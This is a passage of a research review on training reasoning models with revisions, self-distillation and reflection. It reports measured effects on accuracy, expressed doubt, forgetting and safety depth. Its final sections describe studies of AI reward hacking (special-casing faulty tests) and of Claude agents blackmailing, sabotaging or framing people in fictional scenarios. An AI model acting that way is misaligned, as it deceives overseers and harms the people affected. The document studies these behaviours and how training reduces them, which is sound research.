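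A finished revision usually keeps the division by 0.8 but leaves out the wrong answer of 96 dollars and the doubt that led away from it. That may do no harm if the model only answers in a few lines. But a reasoning model may depend on such doubts to reach its answers, and training on text without them could teach it to stop writing them.

### Revising before and after the first candidate

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model to find every candidate answer in the working of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They defined reflection as everything after the first candidate answer. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Over 90% of the steps from one candidate to the next left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right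 one.

A model's first solution may already be revised, because the model may have abandoned several approaches before reaching it. *FoE* (2026) examined how reasoning models dealt with their errors. Up to the first solution, 67.1% of the responses to errors were real corrections and 32.4% only looked like corrections. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct were the most common responses. Most of the useful revising therefore seems to happen before the model proposes a solution.

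*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also found that reasoning models rarely make substantial changes after answering. However, explicitly prompting them to reflect more fully fixed 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had failed.

### How a solution changes the reasoning

Kim and colleagues tested how extra information affects the doubt a model expresses. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, 100 maths problems that it solved at most half the time. The model answered them with four different amounts of information, and the researchers counted ten words that often signal uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

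| What the model could see | Right answers | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer | Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its working | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its working | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

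When the model was given the full solution, its answers were a seventh as long and contained 21 times fewer uncertainty words. Length doesn't explain the whole drop, because uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens also fell by two thirds. Its next-token predictions were also more confident on average, so more than its style had changed.

The solution without its working, only about 640 tokens long, raised accuracy from 30% to 78% but had little effect on length or expressed doubt. A critique normally reveals less than a full worked solution, so a revision based on one may keep more of the model's usual hesitation. This is a guess from a similar case, since Kim and colleagues did not test critiques.

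### Fine-tuning on confident answers

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on its own correct answers. One training set had 800 answers the model wrote when given only the problem, averaging about 12,000 tokens. The other had 800 it wrote when also given the full solution, averaging about 2,000 tokens. The table shows the trained models' accuracy when they were given only the problem.

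| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers written unaided | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

The training data contained no wrong answers, so they can't explain the damage. Fine-tuning alone can't explain it either, since training on unaided answers changed the scores very little. The guided answers express less doubt than the unaided ones, but other differences could also explain the damage. The guided answers are a sixth as long, so the model may have learned to stop before it had written enough intermediate steps. They may also contain ideas taken from the solution that the model could not have found alone, which would be a form of the information gap between a reviser and a drafter.

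In a companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed the second of these problems by not showing the models any solutions. They told each of five models to reason without expressing uncertainty or doubt, collected 800 correct answers from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own answers. The table shows how many of the 30 AIME 2024 problems each model solved in a single attempt.

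| Model | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, a difference of only two problems. Across all five models, correct answers fell from 53 to 28, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The Qwen2.5-7B result is weak evidence about doubt for another reason. The researchers found only 11 answers out of 4,800 in which this model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right result. A visible error prompted all 11 corrections. The model probably showed little spontaneous doubt to begin with, so part of its decline may come from fine-tuning on answers written under an unusual instruction. The results for the two DeepSeek models are more informative because 31% to 35% of their successful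 corrections began without a visible error.

Those unprompted doubts are often mistaken. In the four reasoning models that Kim and colleagues examined, only 24.4% on average occurred when the reasoning had gone wrong. The rest questioned reasoning that was right so far. Even unreliable doubts can be worth having, though, because a false alarm may add only a few sentences, while a missed error can ruin the answer.

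To test this more directly, the researchers cut off wrong answers from two Qwen3 base models at various points and added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. About 15% of the failed answers then ended correctly. When the researchers restarted answers near their end without the added sentence, almost none ended correctly. This shows that a general doubt can start a useful correction without identifying the error. The test used only wrong answers, so it couldn't measure how often the same sentence would spoil a right one, and the net benefit is unknown.

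### Token-by-token training with a confident reviser

Kim and colleagues next tested SDPO, giving the reviser a correct solution. After DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained this way on about 14,000 maths problems, its score fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023. GRPO on the same problems raised the AIME score from 54.7% to 56.0% and the AMC score from 89.3% to 91.1%. Removing the working from the solution given to the reviser made the drop smaller but did not prevent it.

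Other models got worse too. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B lost 12.1% of its score in long-reasoning mode and Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9%. With long reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B went from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024 and from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023, with answers about half as long. GRPO improved its AMC score by about 36 points, but with much longer answers.

The token scores help explain the loss of doubt. The drafter and the reviser differed more than average on every common uncertainty word, and almost seven times as much as average on one form of "Hmm". A reviser that can see the solution is less likely to continue with "Hmm", so training lowers the probability of that word. GPT-5.4, which judged whole expressions and not just the ten chosen words, counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per answer before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

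An example from AIME 2024 shows what such an answer can look like. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The SDPO-trained model correctly worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the digits in the top row must add up to 8. But it then left out the top-row condition and counted ten choices for each column, which gives 1,000. Its only check was on the example grid in the question, which satisfies every condition and so couldn't expose the mistake. The GRPO-trained model kept returning to the conditions and reached the right answer, 45.

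Asking the reviser to include more uncertainty did not solve the problem. Its answers grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens and their uncertainty words from 8.8 to 31.4, but both figures remained far below the unaided ones. The drafter did slightly better after training with this reviser but still lost much of its original accuracy.

### Penalising the words of doubt

Kim and colleagues penalised these ten words during GRPO to test whether losing them causes harm. Every time the model wrote one of them, training made that word less likely, even if the answer was right. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, but the drop was smaller than with SDPO, possibly because models can express doubt in other ways.

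This is stronger evidence than the fine-tuning results because no solution influenced the text. But it doesn't separate the effect of doubt from that of length, since both fell together. The researchers would also need to penalise ten equally common words unrelated to doubt, because discouraging any common word could disrupt a model's reasoning.

In the companion study, Kim and colleagues ran a similar test without training. When they prevented two larger DeepSeek models from writing uncertainty words, accuracy dropped by around 10%. In some answers the models expressed doubt in other ways, so the test probably removed only part of the behaviour.

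### Why chemistry improved and mathematics did not

These losses seem to conflict with the gains that Hübotter and colleagues reported for SDPO in chemistry and programming, where answers also became shorter and less hesitant. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, meaning how many kinds of problem the model has to handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions cover the same types. In programming, the model was trained and tested on the same problems. The maths training set is far more varied, and the tests used different problems.

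They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning switched off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. As the number of problems grew, GRPO's answers got longer and its scores on other maths tests improved. SDPO's scores on those tests were lowest after training on the fewest problems, and they stayed below the untrained model's even with the full training set.

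The result makes sense if doubt helps most when the model has to search for a method. Once it has practised the same few kinds of question many times, it can go straight to a method that works. The experiment supports this explanation for mathematics but is only indirect evidence about chemistry, because Kim and colleagues varied the number of maths problems, not the number of chemistry question types. Balancing a reaction may also require less searching than a competition problem.

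### Doubt, length and the points where reasoning branches

Counting uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens partly controls for response length. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this rate for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025 in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The rate fell from 10.3 to 7.9 after self-distillation with a solution in the reviser's context, and accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.9%.

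Peng and colleagues then repeated the training but skipped the half of the tokens the model was least certain about. The rate of uncertainty words recovered to 10.7, but accuracy stayed at 33.9%. They argue that skipping those tokens also removed the reviser's most useful corrections.

Their own method keeps some of both. The training target mixes the reviser's predictions with the original model's wherever the model is uncertain and the reviser gives the chosen word a lower probability than the model did. Accuracy rose to 40.6%, above the untrained model, although the rate of uncertainty words was only 8.6, so a model can evidently write fewer doubts and still reason better. Across four maths tests, the untrained model averaged 49.8%, ordinary self-distillation 47.7% and this method 51.8%.

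More doubt can accompany worse reasoning. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), ordinary self-distillation made the model use more uncertainty words, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. A variant that trains the model's attention produced shorter, more accurate answers with fewer of these words. Its right answers contained 12.1 uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.4 under ordinary self-distillation. With both methods, wrong answers contained more than right ones, as you would expect, since a model that is stuck has more to be unsure about. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) pushed a model away from a reviser that had seen the solution. The model expressed more uncertainty, but its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and performance collapsed.

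The number of doubts is therefore a poor target for training. It seems to matter more whether the model can still change direction at points where several continuations are plausible. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) tested this by overriding the model's choices at its most uncertain tokens. Final answers became less accurate and the model revised less, while the same intervention at more certain or random tokens had much weaker effects. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that putting more of the solution in the context reduced the number of such branching points in a reasoning model, but hardly changed it in a model trained to follow instructions without long reasoning.

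One remedy is to give the reviser less information about the solution. *MASS* (2026) hides different parts of the solution and combines the resulting predictions. Answers still became shorter, but much less than with ordinary self-distillation, and uncertainty words gradually returned after a small initial drop. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full solution with more abstract help, such as the name of a strategy or the problem's category. The most effective kind of help depended on the task and the size of the model.

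Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, went further and gave the reviser a worked solution to a different problem. With long reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 45.0% with the right solution and to 55.8% with the unrelated one. Kim and colleagues had measured a slight loss for the same model in the same mode. Ichihara and colleagues followed an earlier recipe that, according to Kim and colleagues, trains only on the beginning of each answer and changes the model less at each step. So self-distillation with a solution is not always harmful, and much depends on how much the training changes the model.

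It is uncertain how much of this applies to critique-based revisions, because a critique such as "you took 20% of the wrong price" leaves the reviser most of the work, while a full solution leaves almost none. Short answers are also not bad in themselves, since SD-Zero's final answers were slightly shorter than the untrained model's and considerably more accurate. The closest test would be to fine-tune one copy of a reasoning model on revisions that keep their doubts and abandoned steps, and another copy on the same revisions without them, with the two sets matched for length.

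### Pretraining on mistakes and their corrections

The opposite approach is to leave mistakes in the training text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models*, using artificial maths problems in which some quantities depend on others. A program wrote the problems and solutions, so the researchers knew where each error was. Before a correct step, they sometimes inserted the name of a quantity that the solver could not calculate yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back". They trained language models from scratch on solutions with or without these false starts, for the same number of tokens.

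Training problems needed up to 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, accuracy was 78% after training on error-free solutions and 94% after training on solutions in which each step had a 50% chance of a false start. The second model also saw fewer problems during training, because its solutions were longer. Excluding the mistakes from the loss barely helped. At the 50% rate, average accuracy across all the tests was 97.7% with the mistakes excluded and 97.5% with them included.

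Training on mistakes need not teach a model to make them often. With a 20% error rate in the training data, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The text in that data continues with a correct step 80% of the time, and the mistakes are spread over many possible quantities, so a model that favours the most probable continuation will usually choose a correct step. This protection is weaker at a 50% error rate, where the model went back two to four times on the harder problems.

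Recognising a mistake was much easier than correcting it. A detector that made only small changes to the error-free model identified false starts with 99% accuracy. But when Ye and colleagues had the model rewrite a step each time the detector found an error, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to about 80%. The model often needed a different idea, which another random attempt did not reliably produce.

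Adding corrections after pretraining worked poorly. The researchers fine-tuned the error-free model on text with a 20% error rate using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. Average accuracy ended between 85.2% and 92.9%, compared with 91.8% before fine-tuning and 96.2% for a model pretrained on the same kind of text. Training all the parameters raised accuracy to 96.9%, but it took as much text as the original pretraining.

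This appears to contradict the companion study by Kim and colleagues, in which 800 examples were enough to teach some models to express and use doubt. The examples came from strong reasoning models and contained the word "wait" an average of 77 times per answer. After fine-tuning on them, three Qwen models scored up to 2.6 times as high on AIME 2024, while other models of similar size and ability got worse. The models that improved had already given reasonable probabilities to words that express uncertainty. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out a habit that pretraining has prepared but not easily create a new one. That would also explain the failure in Ye's experiment, where the pretraining text had no corrections.

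Artificial mistakes can also help. Ye and colleagues took a quantity from later in a correct solution and inserted it early as a false start, although it could sometimes already be calculated at that point. At a 10% rate, this raised average accuracy from 91.8% to 95.5%. At 50%, it lowered accuracy to 74.6%, perhaps because too many valid steps then appeared as mistakes. Records of drafts, critiques and revisions could supply similar text, but a critic that often rejects sound work might lower accuracy in the same way. These false starts were also very simple, since each stopped after naming a quantity, before any wrong calculation. Real drafts often contain errors that become visible only many lines later.

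### What reflection-rich training improves

Kang and colleagues ran a related experiment with real reasoning text. They took correct solutions with at least six candidate answers, cut them after each of the first six, and had the original model write a proper ending for each version. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of versions. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the one with the least.

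Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers had a final accuracy 4.05 points higher than models trained on solutions with one. The extra examples of checking in the training solutions mostly improved the answer that the models gave before any checking. The accuracy of this first candidate accounted for 3.75 of the points, and later reflection for only 0.3. The models trained on six candidates used about as many tokens to reach their first candidate as those trained on one, but wrote about 5,600 more tokens afterwards.

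Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflection shows the model several ways of solving the same problem. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. They could test it by comparing training on these reflections with training on several independent solutions to each problem, using the same number of tokens. If both worked equally well, variety would be enough to explain the gain.

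A second experiment varied the kind of reflection instead of the amount. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one solution in which a wrong candidate answer was later corrected and another in which every candidate was right. They made five training sets, in which between 0% and 100% of the solutions contained a correction. Llama's accuracy ranged from 25.6% to 27.3% and Qwen's from 43.1% to 44.8%, with no trend in either. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed at about 4% to 6%.

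Ye's corrections helped and Kang's did not, but the two experiments removed different things. Kang's solutions without corrected candidate answers could still contain doubts and abandoned steps before the first candidate, where most real correction seems to happen. Ye's error-free text had no false starts at all. Kang's results therefore support worrying less about whether the training text includes a complete wrong answer, but they don't support deleting doubts and abandoned steps from the working.

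Counts of reflective phrases are weaker evidence that training on mistakes teaches correction, because a model can also write more of these phrases when it makes more errors. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) kept mistakes in its training text, and its model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on AIME 2024, compared with 60 for a baseline. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) used better measures and reports that training on corrected mistakes improved both direct solving and the success of attempted corrections. But it defines direct solving as the share of correctly answered problems that the model solved without reflecting, which can rise just because the model reflects less often.

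Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the first candidate in Kang's comparisons. In a 7-billion-parameter model, first-candidate accuracy rose by 7.7 points and the benefit of reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) found the reverse in video question-answering models. Rewarding the final answer turned reflection from harmful to useful, but the initial answer's accuracy stayed flat.

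The formula for the revision gain suggests why both can happen. With fix rate f and break rate b, adding the gain to the first candidate's accuracy a gives

final accuracy = f + a × (1 − f − b).

Improving the first candidate by one point improves the final answer by only 1 − f − b points, where f is the fix rate and b is the break rate. When a model seldom changes its answers, f and b are near zero and almost the whole reward depends on the first candidate. With a fix rate of 60% and a break rate of 10%, a one-point improvement in the first candidate adds only 0.3 points, so the better the model becomes at fixing its mistakes, the less reward it gains by avoiding them. Rewarding only the revision gain would be worse, because each additional point of first-candidate accuracy would lower the expected reward by f + b, or 0.7 points in this example.

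## Whether the gains hold on new tasks and under pressure

A model that learns to give better first answers on one test may do the same on new prompts of the same kind but not on different tasks. The improvement may also disappear when a conversation leads the model away from what it was trained to do.

Most of the evidence so far comes from new prompts of the same kind as those used in training, such as the Python problems CodeGen solved after training on repaired programs. A few results cover a slightly wider range. RLTF's training on stories also improved other kinds of writing, and crowdworkers tested Constitutional AI's student in conversations they made up themselves. Few experiments measured whether the models got worse at unrelated tasks.

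### Learning a new task without losing old ones

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from example answers. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the examples. In self-distillation, the model wrote its own answers, and a copy of it scored them token by token. The copy acted as the reviser, but it saw an example answer instead of a critique.

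They trained separate models on chemistry questions, on choosing the right software tool for a request, and on medical questions. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the new task, then the average score on six tests of other abilities. For the third row, they followed fine-tuning with training on general prompts, using the original model as teacher, to restore abilities the model had lost.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
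|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% / 65.5% | 42.9% / 65.5% | 30.1% / 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 66.2% / 53.4% | 63.2% / 56.0% | 35.5% / 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then restoration | 66.0% / 60.2% | 63.1% / 63.7% | 35.6% / 62.6% |
| Self-distillation | 70.2% / 64.5% | 70.6% / 65.4% | 40.2% / 65.4% |

Self-distillation did best on every new task and lowered scores for other abilities by at most one point on average. The score for following precise instructions fell further after chemistry training, from 74.3% to 66.8%, although ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 35.3%. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills and fine-tuning did not.

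These tests used new questions, but of the kinds the models had practised, so Kim and colleagues' point about task coverage may apply here too. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, then asked indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid that year. The model scored 98% on these after self-distillation and 80% after fine-tuning. On direct questions, where answers had to include every detail, the scores were 89% and 80%.

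The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copy that scored the answers was given both the source article and the example answer, while fine-tuning used only questions and answers. On the direct questions, self-distillation scored 75% with the article alone and lower still with the example answer alone, which is the same information fine-tuning used to score 80%. The extra information therefore accounts for self-distillation's advantage in this experiment, at least on direct questions.

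For tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the model on answers written by the informed copy, which is close to training directly on revisions. This worked better than fine-tuning on the original examples but not as well as scoring the model's own answers. They compared only accuracy on the new task, so it is unclear how much this training made the model forget.

A model with 3 billion parameters learned less from self-distillation than from fine-tuning, presumably because it made poor use of the example in its context. Self-distillation beat fine-tuning by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion, but training took about four times as long. It was also hard to use self-distillation to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out long reasoning.

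### How fresh the model's own answers must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) show in *Retaining by Doing* that a model's own revisions aren't necessarily safe to train on, even though they are already close to its usual style. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, then measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including maths and two safety tests. The table gives that drop in percentage points for the two smallest models. A negative number is an improvement.

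| Model and source of the answers | Trained on instructions | Trained on knowledge | Trained on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, answers from a 70B model | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, its own answers from before training | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, fresh answers (GRPO) | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, answers from a 70B model | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, its own answers from before training | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
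| Qwen 1.5B, fresh answers (GRPO) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training directly on stored revisions is most like fine-tuning a model on answers it wrote before training began. In two of the three tasks, the Llama model forgot as much after training on its own old answers as after training on a larger model's, or slightly more. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, fine-tuning matched the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. A developer who trains on revisions could similarly have the current model draft and revise again before each pass, though this would take more computing.

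GRPO avoided forgetting without learning less. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on Countdown by 60.4 points, compared with 25.5 for fine-tuning on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. The exception was instruction following, where GRPO gained 18.4 points and fine-tuning gained 25.2. Even there, scores on other tasks fell by only 3.4 points with GRPO, compared with 27.8 with fine-tuning.

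Chen and colleagues tested two explanations, other than the use of fresh answers, for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group learned less than those trained with GRPO, but usually forgot just as little. The use of fresh answers is therefore the most likely cause.

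Part of the reason is that fine-tuning raises the scores of unlikely tokens much more than reinforcement learning does. Suppose the model gives the desired token a probability of q. Fine-tuning raises the token's score, before conversion to a probability, in proportion to 1 − q. Reinforcement learning can reward the token only when the model happens to write it, so the average increase is proportional to q × (1 − q). If q is 0.01, the increase from fine-tuning is 100 times as large. Other abilities depend on the same parameters, so many such increases are likely to disturb them.

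Chen and colleagues explain the difference through the two directions of KL divergence. Fine-tuning minimises the divergence averaged over the target's answers, while reinforcement learning minimises it averaged over the model's own answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same distinction to explain their results. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented an old skill and a new one as two bell curves. Moving the second curve to its new target by fine-tuning reduced the overlap with the old skill by 0.12, while reinforcement learning left the old skill almost intact. When a single curve had to cover both skills, fine-tuning caused slightly less forgetting, with a loss of 0.64 compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning.

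The direction of the divergence may matter less than who writes the training text. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the direction used in fine-tuning worked best at each token, as long as the student had written the answer. In the bell-curve simulation, training on the model's own samples also caused forgetting when the new target was far enough away. A revision that corrects one step should therefore be easier to learn without forgetting than one that requires a new approach.

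### Errors that grow with length

A model trained only on good text isn't trained to continue bad text. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem for programs that learn to drive or play games by copying an expert. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would have reached. Its first mistake may put it in a situation its training never covered, and in the worst case it then gets every later step wrong.

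In a task of T steps, the first mistake comes at step t with a probability of roughly ε and can spoil all the steps from there on. The expected number of mistakes is then about

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT² / 2.

If ε is 0.001, this is about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 20 in 200. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. The general upper bound is εT², and Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length, but this is a worst case. Language models are trained on plenty of text containing mistakes before any fine-tuning, so they may recover better than a driving program trained only on good driving.

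Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the student act and then asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the student reached. The student trains on these answers and all the earlier data, and the process repeats. The student's shortfall relative to the expert then grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the largest shortfall that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert recovers within a few steps, u stays small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and DAgger's advantage disappears. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models.

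Token-by-token scoring works in nearly the same way, with the drafter as the student and the reviser as the expert. It also depends on recovery, which fails if the reviser continues an error instead of correcting it.

Direct training on revisions gives the student no such practice, and training on the revising step usually shows it bad text only as a complete draft. But the bad text is incomplete when a user interrupts a bad answer halfway through, or when the model makes a mistake early in its answer.

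### Safety that depends on the opening words

Refusals of harmful requests show how gains from training can fail under pressure. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their pretrained versions. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Even the pretrained versions gave mostly safe answers once the answer began with a refusal. Safety training can therefore appear to work while teaching the model little more than how to begin its answer. If something gets the model past the opening without a refusal, it becomes much more likely to comply.

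Qi and colleagues trace this to ordinary training data. People who write example refusals don't start with half of a harmful answer and then refuse to continue. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply such examples either, because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces harmful text that training could penalise. Revisions written to remove harm probably have the same weakness, since the finished text is normally harmless from its first word.

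The proposed remedy is to add examples that begin badly and then turn into a refusal. After this training, the model differed from its pretrained version further into the answer and often resisted common attacks better. The order of the training examples may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly training lowered the probability of each token in unsafe answers. Over a whole answer, the effect was about three times as large as with standard preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, it was 2.7 times as large.

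Another approach, used in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), is to train the model to produce a marker when its answer has become unsafe and then start again. The user sees only the new answer, but the abandoned text stays in the model's context and can help the model make the new answer safer. Answers written after a restart were almost always safe.

Restarting is wasteful if a long answer contains only one bad sentence, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) has the model return to where the problem began and replace only that part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) simplifies this by having the model name the type of violation and how far to go back. According to the same paper, methods that restart the answer usually leave the harmful passage out of the loss, so the model learns to react to the passage without learning to write it. This trains the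 revising step within a single answer. It need not make the model less likely to start badly, so the safer answer the user sees may be a good revision rather than a good first draft.

### Unwanted habits from acceptable outputs

Filtering the revisions doesn't remove every effect of the reviser's context. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the wrong case, which the researchers counted as a hack. When told to pass the tests even if this required such exceptions, the model wrote hacks 28% of the time.

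They then built a training set without any hacks. For each problem, they sampled up to ten answers to find an honest one. They used a model judge to remove any remaining hacks and checked many of the 146 final examples by hand. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the original instruction still in the prompt, and another without it.

On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the instruction hacked less than before, as expected after training on honest programs, but the copy trained without it hacked significantly more, even though every program in its training data was honest.

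The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the answers, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one answer, it considered working around the incorrect expectations before settling on the correct logic. Such thoughts are a response to the instruction when it is in the prompt, but training on the same answers without the instruction teaches the model to have them unprompted.

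GPT-4o also hacked more after training on these answers without the instruction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less after this training. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. Since other models picked up the tendency too, a hidden signal that affects only GPT-4o-mini doesn't explain the whole effect. The study didn't test training on the programs alone, without the reasoning. Several readers predicted that this would make the effect mostly vanish, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that the test would be valuable. The result also comes from only one small coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

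Direct training on revisions makes the same kind of switch when it drops the draft and critique. The risk depends on what the critique asks for. In a coding loop, the critique is often a list of failed tests, which could lead the reviser to write about satisfying tests even when its programs are honest. If the critique instead asks for a less harmful answer, any trace it leaves in the revision is more likely to help. Azarbal and others later made this kind of switch deliberately, generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and reinforcing them under more permissive ones.

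Revisions without visible reasoning probably carry less of this, but models can still pick up short phrases from them. Shenfeld and colleagues' models sometimes opened with words like "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss removed most of these openings without lowering accuracy.

### Training on principles and the reasons for them

The most direct evidence on whether revisions teach something general comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent with tools in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then fine-tuned it on several sets of example answers.

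| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, answered under an added ethical instruction | about 3% |
| Advice to users with an ethical dilemma, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users with an ethical dilemma, with the final rewrite | about 1% |

The model behaved well in every example in the second and third rows. For the third row, an extra instruction asked the model to consider its role and to act openly and within established rules, and the researchers removed that instruction before training. Its answers then contained more explicit ethical reasoning. As in the coding experiment, the actions in the training data were acceptable and the surrounding text made a large difference, but here the text helped.

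For the advice data, Claude first answered under an instruction to follow *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for the model. Claude then read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote its answer. Fine-tuning used only the user's request and the rewritten answer, as in direct training on revisions. Without the rewriting step, training hardly improved on the original 22%.

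In the training examples, Claude advised users on their dilemmas in a chat, while in the test scenarios Claude faced the dilemma itself and could act on it. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on roughly 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. So training on revised answers can improve first answers on a clearly different task, at least when both tasks depend on the same principles.

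It is less certain that revising itself made the difference. The rewriting step also showed the model a specific section of the constitution, which it may not have had when it wrote its first answer. A first attempt with the same section in the prompt might have been as good, just as better instructions accounted for most of Self-Refine's apparent gain on one task. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could combine the two steps. They don't report how well the trained model revises.

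Good results on prompts similar to the training data did not reliably predict behaviour elsewhere. Training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on a separate automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour seems to depend on the name.

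Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents and of good example answers persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that this training would prevent a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encouraged cheating.

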